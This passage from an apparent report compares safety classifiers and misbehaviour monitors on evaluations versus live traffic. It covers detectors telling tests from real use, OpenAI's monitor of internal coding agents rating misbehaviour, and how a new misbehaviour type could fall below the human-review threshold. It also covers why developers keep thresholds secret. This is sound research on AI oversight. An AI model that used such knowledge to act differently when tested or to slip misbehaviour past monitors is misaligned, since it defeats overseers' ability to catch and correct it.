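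In the same study, a GPT-5.2 detector judged whether conversations were tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of items from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations and 5.12% of conversations from the simulated deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the detector's success largely to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

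A P–P plot of safety scores might not show this difference. One of the traditional evaluations was AIME, a mathematics competition. A safety classifier would probably give its problems very low scores, as it does most live traffic, so the curve could stay close to the diagonal even though the two sets of text are easy to tell apart.

The study also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. A reference sample from a single week could therefore misrepresent normal traffic.

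Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat as a substitute for production data, which outsiders can't see. Estimates of misbehaviour rates from WildChat were within about a factor of three of the production rates on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most closely related to agents, which WildChat's short conversations hardly cover. The exchange classifier's flag rate on WildChat was 2.6 times its production rate. This error is similar in size to the average, but flag rates and misbehaviour rates measure different things.

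OpenAI has also tested a classifier on real misbehaviour. The classifier monitors the work of coding agents inside the company and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It caught 100% and 99.1% of cases in two test sets. OpenAI then ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled severity 3, and it rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time. The 97.6% figure may be too high, because OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the classifier rates 3 or 4 and so would rarely find a serious case that it rated lower.

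To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3 or higher. Most of the ratings below 3 were therefore 2, which would still be low enough for most of these cases to escape human review.

### What developers have disclosed

The table lists the main comparisons and what each one published about scores or errors.

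| Source | Traffic | Period | Sample | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Vicuna demo | 30 March–12 April 2023 | 10,166 prompts | Error rates |
| Piet and colleagues | WildChat, with jailbreaks mostly from websites | February–December 2023 | About 23,500 prompts | Error rates and extreme daily scores |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Claude.ai | By January 2025 | 5,000 conversations | Refusal rates |
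| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude production traffic | December 2025 for the final system | Not stated in the main text | Flag rates |
| Kramár and colleagues | Google products, plus constructed prompts | By January 2026 | Varies by dataset | Error rates |
| *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* | ChatGPT | August 2025–March 2026 | About 1.3 million conversations | Misbehaviour rates |
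| OpenAI | Internal coding agents | By April 2026 | 84 labelled transcripts | Recall |

No developer seems to have published a P–P plot comparing a safety classifier's scores on an evaluation set and on production traffic, or any other comparison of the two full distributions. One could exist in a long system card or a little-noticed appendix. Leong published score distributions for four classifiers, but they came from 500 test prompts per classifier, not live traffic.

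We can only guess at the reasons. Privacy is probably one, since Piet and colleagues say data restrictions make it infeasible to test detectors directly on providers' traffic. But a distribution of scores needn't reveal anything about individual users, so privacy is unlikely to be the only reason.

Developers may also want to keep their thresholds secret. Anyone who knows the distribution of scores and the flag rate can estimate the threshold, which could help an attacker who has access to a similar classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* leaves out some details of its method for security reasons. A lack of labels may matter too, because a developer who published a large difference in scores might be unable to say whether the classifier had become less accurate.

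A P–P plot would avoid part of the security problem, because it wouldn't reveal the threshold or any individual score. If a developer also published the flag rate on the evaluation set, readers could find the live flag rate from the curve, provided the plot was detailed enough near the corner.
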